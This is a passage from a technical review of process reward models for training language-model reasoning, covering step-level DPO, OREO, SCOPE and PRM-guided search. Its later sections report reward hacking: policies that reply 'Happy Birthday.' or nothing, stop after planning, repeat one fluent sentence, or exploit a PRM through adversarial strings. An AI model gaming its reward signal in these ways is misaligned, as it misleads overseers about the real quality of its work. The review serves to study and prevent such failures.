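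Human labels are rare in this literature. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that get step judgements from tree search, stronger language models or the policy's evaluation of its own work. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a PRM trained with rollout labels to build pairs for its Step-DPO baseline. The measured gains support comparing steps instead of whole solutions, but they don't show how much better the pairs would be with human labels.

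### Step-level pairs for questions that need a search

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) applies the idea to question answering in which a model searches Wikipedia between reasoning steps. Kim and colleagues used QwQ-32B to judge every step in 31,728 attempts at 2,000 questions. To pass, a step had to be logical and supported by the retrieved text. They then trained a PRM on these verdicts and the reasons for them.

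QwQ-32B kept labelling steps after the first error, because a policy can recover from a bad search by making a better one. The PRM then guided a tree search over 5,000 questions, and the pairs came from neighbouring steps with clearly different values. Those values combined the PRM's assessment with the quality of the final answers further down the tree. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on final answers, but their own pairs also partly rely on them.

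Averaged over five test sets, the trained policy gave exactly the expected answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the best competitor, StepSearch. Search-R1, which learns from final answers alone, scored 32.0% after training on roughly 170,000 examples. When Kim and colleagues removed the PRM from their own method and built the pairs from final answers, the score fell to 32.7%, so the PRM's judgements added about 1.8 points. Replacing DPO with ordinary fine-tuning had a larger effect, lowering the score to 30.2%, which suggests that the policy learned a good deal from the rejected steps.

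### Adding rewards to stored solutions

A developer can also train without pairs by running a PRM over the stored solutions, recording its scores as the missing step rewards, and applying any offline reinforcement learning algorithm to the result. If the goal is correct answers, the change in the estimated chance of success is a safer reward than the chance itself, as Jia and colleagues' counterexample illustrates.

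Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, tested this recipe on simulated robots, video games and driving. About 100 crowd workers compared short clips of behaviour. The team fitted reward models to their choices, used these to add a reward to every step of the stored data, and trained policies with three offline algorithms. On nine datasets of walking, hopping and running robots, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, the algorithms coped very differently:

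| Algorithm | Designers' rewards | Rewards learned from crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 81.6 | 73.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.3 | 50.1 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 51.9 |

On one hopping dataset, conservative Q-learning's score fell from 95.1 to 1.8 with a reward model trained on crowd workers' choices between clips. Noise in those choices can't be the whole reason, since the score was only 2.1 when a program made the choices from the true rewards. With a different reward-model architecture, the same crowd labels gave 53.0. A reward model that works with one algorithm can evidently fail with another. However, the workers compared clips instead of judging individual steps, and robot control is very different from written mathematics.

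Two prominent methods for language models learn step values without a PRM. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) fits the policy to target values for each step by minimizing squared error. The targets come from tree search or from a model trained on outcomes. OREO learns the values and the policy together.

### OREO: learning a policy and its values together

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, designed OREO for stored solutions that carry only a mark for the final answer. It starts from an equation that the best policy $\pi^*$ and its value function $V^*$ must satisfy at every step:

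$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The value $V^*(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onwards, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The equation, known as the soft Bellman equation, gives how much more often the best policy should take a step than the starting policy does. The reward $r_t$ is 0 in the middle of a solution, so this ratio depends only on how much the step changes the value.

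Suppose the value is 0.5 and there are two possible next steps, a good one that raises it to 0.6 and a bad one that lowers it to 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy takes the good step $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as often as the starting policy and the bad step $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ times as often. For the best policy's probabilities to sum to 1, the starting policy must take the good step about 36% of the time. The best policy then takes it about 97% of the time.

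OREO trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a separate value model $V_\phi$ to satisfy the equation on the stored solutions. It adds up the equation from step $t$ to the end, which gives an error for each step:

$$\delta_t = V_\phi(s_t) - R_t + \beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

$R_t$ is 1 if the solution reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Both models are trained to minimize the average of $\delta_t^2$. The policy's loss treats the log-ratios of later steps as constants, so each error adjusts only the current step. It also includes an extra penalty for drift.

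To see how this assigns credit, suppose the value before some step is 0.8 at the start of training, when all the log-ratios are 0. If the solution ends in the right answer, $\delta_t$ is −0.2, and training raises the step's probability slightly. If the solution fails, $\delta_t$ is 0.8, and training lowers the probability four times as strongly. When 80% of the solutions that contain a harmless step succeed, the two effects cancel out. A fatal step always leads to failure, so its probability only goes down. Steps after the mistake start from a low value, so their probabilities change little.

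The cancelling works directly only if many stored solutions pass through the same point. This is rare in written text, so the value model has to generalise from similar solutions. OREO also depends on coverage.

Wang and colleagues sampled 10 or 16 solutions to each training problem and compared OREO with simpler ways of using them. One was rejection sampling, which here means training the model to imitate only the solutions that reached the right answer.

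| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model | MATH, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% |

OREO beat the best alternative by 2.0 to 2.4 points in every column, while DPO never did better than plain imitation. The gap was larger in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In environments absent from the training data, OREO succeeded in 79.1% of tasks, compared with 69.4% for DPO and 68.7% for rejection sampling.

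Credit assignment seems to be part of the reason. DPO's loss uses the soft Bellman equation only in its summed form, over the whole solution. When Wang and colleagues restricted OREO's policy training in the same way, accuracy dropped. Treating each reasoning step as one action worked about as well as treating each token as one. Implementation also matters. Their reproduction of DQO, a method so similar to OREO that special cases of the two are identical, reached only 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH with the smaller model.

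The value model that OREO produces resembles a PRM trained on rollout labels. In one example, a false line about how much money a girl has lowers the value from 0.82 to 0.39. Using the value model to guide beam search improved accuracy on MATH500 by up to 17.9% relative to a single attempt. The soft Bellman equation allows a reward at every step, so PRM scores could be used as step rewards. Wang and colleagues rewarded only the last step, based on the final answer, so their results don't show whether human step labels would have helped further.

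### Training on solutions that a frozen PRM selects

If the policy is allowed to generate new solutions, a PRM trained on the old labels can select which ones the policy trains on. Uesato and colleagues repeat rounds of search and imitation, which they call expert iteration.

Their three versions differ in the search:

- **PRM:** the PRM picks the best of 96 candidates for each step.
- **ORM:** the policy writes 96 whole solutions, and the ORM picks the best.
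- **Final answers:** the policy writes 96 whole solutions, and an answer key removes the wrong ones.

The team ran five rounds of each and kept the best. They chose it by its error on the test problems, so all the results probably slightly overstate performance. The policies started either from a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions or from a few-shot model, which was given only five worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned policies used the same reward model throughout, because retraining it had made little difference in early experiments. The few-shot policy used a new outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) after each round.

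In the results, "one attempt" means a single solution generated by always taking the most likely next token. The other columns use the best of 96 solutions, as ranked by the PRM for the policies in the first and fourth rows and by an ORM for the rest.

| Starting model and training | Wrong answer, one attempt | Wrong answer, best of 96 | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no further training | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
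| Fine-tuned, final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Fine-tuned, ORM | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Fine-tuned, PRM | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |
| Few-shot, final answers | 36.4% | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Few-shot, ORM | 31.5% | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |

The ranges again reflect disagreement between the two raters. With the best of 96 solutions, PRM training and ORM training are effectively tied. They differ by about three test problems on final answers and by less than one of the 200 rated solutions on trace error.

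When trained on final answers, the few-shot policy had a trace error of 12.4% and the fine-tuned policy only 3.7%. The human-written solutions used for fine-tuning probably account for much of this difference, so the 12.4% figure is not strong evidence against training on final answers. Comparing the few-shot policies with each other is fairer. Among these, training against an ORM instead of the answer key cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels, though the ranges overlap.

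In the single-attempt column, which measures the policy most directly, the policy trained with the ORM got 31.2% of answers wrong, against 34.4% for the one trained with the PRM, a difference of about 42 problems. Training with the PRM was barely better than training with the answer key. The labels may not be the cause, because the two reward models also guided different kinds of search. The PRM was used to choose after every step, which had already done slightly worse than choosing between whole solutions in tests without training. A fair test would use the same search for both.

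### Using a PRM to find the step to repair

A newer approach uses the PRM only to locate mistakes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, add this to reinforcement learning with an answer key, which normally gives a solution no credit if its last line is wrong. Their method, SCOPE, applies when at least two of the policy's attempts at a problem fail:

1. A frozen PRM scores the steps of each failed attempt. The first step to score 0.5 or lower counts as the error.
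2. SCOPE picks the attempt with the largest share of good steps before the error, while avoiding attempts of unusual length.
3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, keeps the good beginning and rewrites the rest.
4. The policy trains on the combined solution, using reinforcement learning for its own steps and weighted imitation for the new ones.

Ren and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of mathematics problems:

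| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | 39.2% |
| The same, with PRM scores added to the reward | 37.7% |
| Replacing whole solutions | 43.4% |
| SCOPE, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewriting | 44.6% |
| SCOPE, with DeepSeek-R1 rewriting | 46.6% |

The same PRM lowered accuracy when used to provide rewards but raised it when used to find errors. One reason may be that finding an error requires only a rough cut-off, whereas the policy keeps trying to increase a reward throughout training.

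Much of the improvement comes from the stronger model, since a PRM can't write a correction. SCOPE's advantage over replacing whole solutions is also less certain than it looks, because the results row for whole-solution replacement matches LUFFY's scores on every benchmark. That baseline may therefore differ from SCOPE in more than where the rewriting starts. SCOPE's PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, learned from automatic labels, but one trained on human labels could do the same job.

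Similar repairs can produce data for fully offline training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes CausalFlow, which changes an AI agent's individual steps to find which one caused a failure. The method then stores the wrong step and a tested correction as a pair for preference training or fitting a reward model.

### Choosing between the methods

The choice depends partly on what a developer has stored and on whether the policy can write more:

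| Method | Data needed | Use of failed solutions | Where coverage matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Solutions with right answers | None | The policy can learn only from stored successes |
| Step-level DPO | Pairs of next steps with the same beginning | The first wrong step, as the rejected example | The pairs must include steps that the policy would write |
| OREO | Any solutions with a mark for the final answer | Every step | The value model must generalise to unfamiliar steps |
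| Expert iteration with a PRM | Problems and a PRM | None directly, though they helped to train the PRM | The PRM must score new steps accurately |
| SCOPE | Problems with answers, a PRM and a stronger model | The steps before the first error | The PRM must find errors in new solutions |

Step-level DPO uses human judgements most directly, but it needs two versions of the same step, and most of PRM800K contains only one. OREO discards the least data, but it can use a human label only after someone converts it into a reward. A frozen PRM lets the policy train on text outside the stored dataset, but the PRM then has to extrapolate to new solutions.

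Collecting fresh solutions between rounds reduces the coverage problem. Wang and colleagues repeated OREO three times, sampling from the updated policy each time, and its accuracy kept rising while that of rejection sampling began to level off. They checked the new solutions against an answer key, so they didn't have to pay labellers. Doing the same with human step labels would mean paying the labellers again or relying on a PRM instead.

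## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against step scores

Training a policy against a frozen PRM relies on scores for solutions that nobody has labelled. The PRM learned from labelled solutions by an earlier policy, and researchers usually test it on similar ones. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to produce solutions that score higher, whether their reasoning is better or the PRM overrates them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the solutions don't improve.

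Best-of-N has less of this risk because it can make any solution at most N times as likely as under the original policy. Training has no such limit, so a phrase that the policy originally wrote in one of 10,000 solutions can end up in all of them. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this down, but several of the projects below set its strength, $\beta$, to just 0.001.

A PRM can be unreliable on harder problems even before training starts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared PRM scores with whether the final answer was right. The two matched reasonably well on MATH500 but much less well on OlympiadBench and DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores.

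### Summing the scores, or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for each step, so a policy can raise its total by padding a solution with easy steps. If every step scores 0.9, a fifteen-step solution gets 13.5 and a five-step solution gets 4.5. If the reward is the lowest step score instead, both solutions get 0.9.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules using a PRM they had trained on PRM800K's human labels. They trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything. By update 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

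One training example, a nine-step solution, shows how this happens. The first three steps describe an approach, the rest carry it out, and the first mistake is in step 5. Each step's credit depends on the rewards from that step onward, and positive credit makes the model more likely to produce the step in future.

| Steps | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: planning | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 | −0.14, −0.19, −0.23 |
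| 4: correct working | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5: first mistake | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6–9: rest of the solution | −0.54, −1.24, −0.54, −0.32 | −0.21, −0.25, −0.08, −0.05 |

Summing the step scores encourages all three planning steps and discourages all six solving steps, so the policy scores highest by stopping after the plan. Taking their minimum discourages every step, the first mistake most strongly.

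Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses a smooth version of the minimum. It replaces each step reward $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

which gives the lowest rewards the most weight. The table uses $T=1$, but training used $T=0.1$, which comes closer to a true minimum. With $T=0.1$, rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become adjusted rewards that add up to about 0.20.

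With this rule and no answer key, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when trained on an answer key alone. It also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. But reward hacking began at update 270, when the policy started replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or writing nothing. These replies contain no mathematical error, and the PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. Using the minimum step score also gives the policy no incentive to continue, because another step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

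Comparing each solution's rewards with an average per step created another loophole. It put solutions with more steps at a disadvantage, so the policy learned to put everything into one very long step. The team avoided this by averaging over tokens instead.

When answer-key rewards were added for 10% of the problems to remedy the empty replies, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of that 4-point gain comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The evidence from the other two starting models is stronger, since the mixed rewards beat the next-best option by 2.0 and 2.7 points. All these scores come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

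AI agents can also learn to keep preparing without finishing the task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent was trained with a fixed weight on step rewards. After update 30, its step rewards kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It kept using tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Fading the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. But on three types of task, the agent then scored 0.568, compared with 0.559 with outcome rewards alone, so the step rewards added very little.

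*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for summed step rewards to be safe: the actions that maximise the total step reward must also maximise the final outcome. Planning forever violates this condition, even if each planning step is scored accurately.

### Fluent steps that are wrong

A policy can also earn high scores with text that only resembles good mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above about 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, as the policy converged on a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

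To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. Little of the rest can have come from better mathematics, since accuracy barely moved.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning, but the results of their other tests are more mixed. When they changed the numbers in a question but kept the old solution, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average, so it was clearly responding to more than fluency. When they removed the question, its score fell by only 0.07. They also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the strings raised the small Skywork PRM's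 average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but they had little effect on the larger Skywork PRM and lowered the Qwen PRM's scores.

The training experiment was also an unusually hard test, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems and so produced little correct reasoning to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues' stronger policies did improve before they started hacking the reward.

A second PRM can help expose the problem. Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy directly on the Qwen PRM's scores, then had Math-Shepherd's PRM score its solutions too. The solutions averaged 0.508 on the Qwen PRM but only 0.033 on Math-Shepherd's. If the reasoning had really improved, both scores should have been high.

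Another remedy is to train the PRM on more convincing mistakes. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model is trained to corrupt correct steps in ways the PRM misses, while the PRM is trained to detect them. This resembles OpenAI's active learning, but without human labellers. But the training can cover only the kinds of error that the first model produces, and corrupting steps wouldn't obviously teach a PRM to reject an empty solution.

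### Reasoning that fails and recovers

Recent reasoning models often try an idea, find that it fails and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was rewarded for its final answers and for following a format rule, but not for its reasoning. While solving $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, the model got partway through the algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation. Such reflection became more common during training, as accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

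First-error labels fit such reasoning badly because labelling stops at the failed attempt, so the PRM gets no examples of a successful recovery. The failed attempt also dominates the score for the whole solution. Suppose one step scores 0.1, and the policy then corrects it and writes nine good steps that score 0.95 each. The minimum step score is 0.1 and the product of the scores is 0.06. A solution with ten doubtful steps at 0.5 has a minimum of 0.5, so training on the minimum would favour it over the corrected solution.

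A PRM for this kind of reasoning has to let a solution get back on track. Let $v_t$ be the probability that the solution is on track after step $t$. Let $e_t$ be the chance that the step introduces an error if there wasn't one, and $c_t$ the chance that it repairs an existing error. A simple model is then

$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1-e_t) + (1-v_{t-1})\,c_t$$

First-error labels in effect set $c_t$ to zero, which turns $v_t$ into the product of conditional step scores. Suppose a mistake has lowered $v$ to 0.1 and the next step has an 80% chance of repairing it, with no risk of a new error. With $c_t = 0.8$, $v$ rises to 0.82, but the product stays at 0.1. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* criticises existing PRMs for failing to model such flexible transitions.

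Labellers can also judge each step after the first error on its merits, as Pandit and colleagues' annotators did. Another option is to reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. If a failed attempt lowers that chance by 0.4 and the correction restores it, the two rewards cancel out. A fixed bonus for every correction would instead reward a policy for making mistakes in order to correct them.

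### Why DeepSeek left step rewards out

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to score either steps or outcomes in reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that policies hacked such models in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward models took a lot of computing and complicated the process.

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found that reasoning in general doesn't divide neatly into small steps, and that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. It also considered reward hacking inevitable with a model-based PRM. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that DeepSeek found PRMs good at choosing among several responses, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computing.

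Later experiments support the objection about hacking. The objection about defining steps is weaker in mathematics, where developers can train a policy to write one step per line. DeepSeek also had an answer key, so its decision is weaker evidence about tasks without one. For helpfulness, which has no answer key, DeepSeek used a learned reward model, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because training with it for longer could lead to hacking.

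Answer keys also have weaknesses. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that they encourage models to guess an answer and check it, since this earns the same reward as deriving it, but says this still needs a controlled experiment. Cheng and colleagues saw a more severe failure in a run that combined an answer checker with a PRM. The checker marked many long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM hadn't flagged the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it.

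### Giving the PRM less control

VeriGate uses the PRM's step scores only when the answer key provides no signal. It builds on GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group average. If every solution fails, the rewards are all equal and the policy learns nothing from them, so VeriGate switches to the PRM. If a policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight solutions will all fail 66% of the time.

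These are average accuracies over six benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer key, with GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer key, with Dr. GRPO, a revised version | 26.6% |
| One PRM score per solution, used always | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per solution, used only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, used always | 21.7% |
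| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The rule about when to use the PRM is evidently the most important part. The gain over Dr. GRPO, a good method without a PRM, is small, at 1.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter policy, but accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 43.6%. The 12% is an average of relative gains, and much of it comes from solving three AIME problems instead of two.

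VeriGate also credits each step with the sum of the scores from that point on, which brings back the incentive to pad. Suppose two failed solutions have five and fifteen steps, all scoring 0.9. The first step gets a credit of 4.5 in the short solution and 13.5 in the long one, while the average credit across all steps in both solutions is about 6.1. Training therefore encourages the long solution's opening and discourages the short one's. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the scores for a problem has no effect, but padding a solution changes only that solution's scores.

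PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) deals with outdated scores by updating the PRM as the policy changes. It uses an implicit PRM, which learns from final answers, so an answer key can label new solutions and nobody has to judge steps. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME works only when outcomes are either right or wrong, and proposes a method that learns from comparisons between two attempts at a task. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, barely above the 48.3% from their own answer-key training.

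A third approach uses step scores to decide where to sample, without changing the reward. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software bugs. The agent begins four attempts at each task, and a PRM scores them every 13 turns. Promising attempts branch into two continuations, and attempts that score far below the rest end early. The policy then trains on the outcomes of all the attempts.

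On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the trained agent solved 27.2%, compared with 22.2% after ordinary GRPO. Random branching reached 24.8%, so the PRM's guidance accounts for about half of the gain. The result also depends on the settings, since the other versions the team tried scored between 22.0% and 26.6%. The PRM still has some influence on the reward, because training treats attempts that the PRM ends early as failures. If such an attempt would have succeeded, the policy learns from a false negative.

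Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies with PURE's minimum rule, using either their unsupervised PRM or one they had trained on the same solutions with human labels. Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began hacking in fewer than 50 updates with the human-labelled PRM, but completed all 532 updates with the unsupervised PRM without any sign of hacking.

A more general model, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked even the unsupervised PRM after about 100 updates by writing one correct opening step and stopping. The same model hacked the human-labelled PRM after about 30 updates by writing almost nothing. Adding answer-key rewards for 10% of the problems didn't reliably help, and in one case hacking began earlier. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' experience.

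To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method on labels from their unsupervised PRM. Policies no longer produced empty replies, although they still hacked the PRM by putting a whole solution into one step. This suggests that the pattern of the labels, not the training method, caused the empty replies. Human labels clearly don't prevent hacking, but this result doesn't show that they are generally worse, since Cheng and colleagues' human-labelled PRM lasted until update 270. Cheng and colleagues did, however, use half the learning rate when training on PRM scores alone.

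### The safety argument and its limits

Process supervision also appeals to safety researchers. Lightman and colleagues argue that it rewards a model for reasoning in a way that people have endorsed, whereas outcome supervision can reward any method that gets the right result. Process supervision may also reduce the incentive to tamper with outcomes, one of Ought's concerns, because a model rewarded for each step gains nothing by corrupting the final measurement.

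That holds only if a step's reward depends on that step alone. Reinforcement learning usually also credits a step with later rewards. Suppose a reviewer takes 0.5 points off a questionable step, but the step lets the model earn 2 more points later. A policy trained on the sum will learn to take the step. Ignoring later rewards would remove this incentive, but the policy would learn to plan ahead only as far as the reviewers do.

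With a frozen process reward model (PRM), people have endorsed only the steps stored in the dataset. They never approved "Happy Birthday." as a solution to a mathematics problem, for example. Training against a PRM may reduce the incentive to corrupt the outcome, but it creates an incentive to exploit the PRM.

People may also be unable to judge advanced steps, since experts already disagree more on Olympiad problems than on school mathematics. Yang and colleagues warn that if a model does the judging instead, the judge and the policy can adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stagnates or declines.

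Even a competent reviewer can judge only what the model writes, which may not show how it reached its answer. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) argues that nearly identical text can come from different internal processes and still earn the same reward. Rewarding how reasoning looks can also make it less informative. The paper proposes a small reward model that scores the policy's hidden states and attention patterns. Adding it to existing training methods improved reasoning performance. But training also changes those internal patterns, so a policy could learn to exploit this reward model too.
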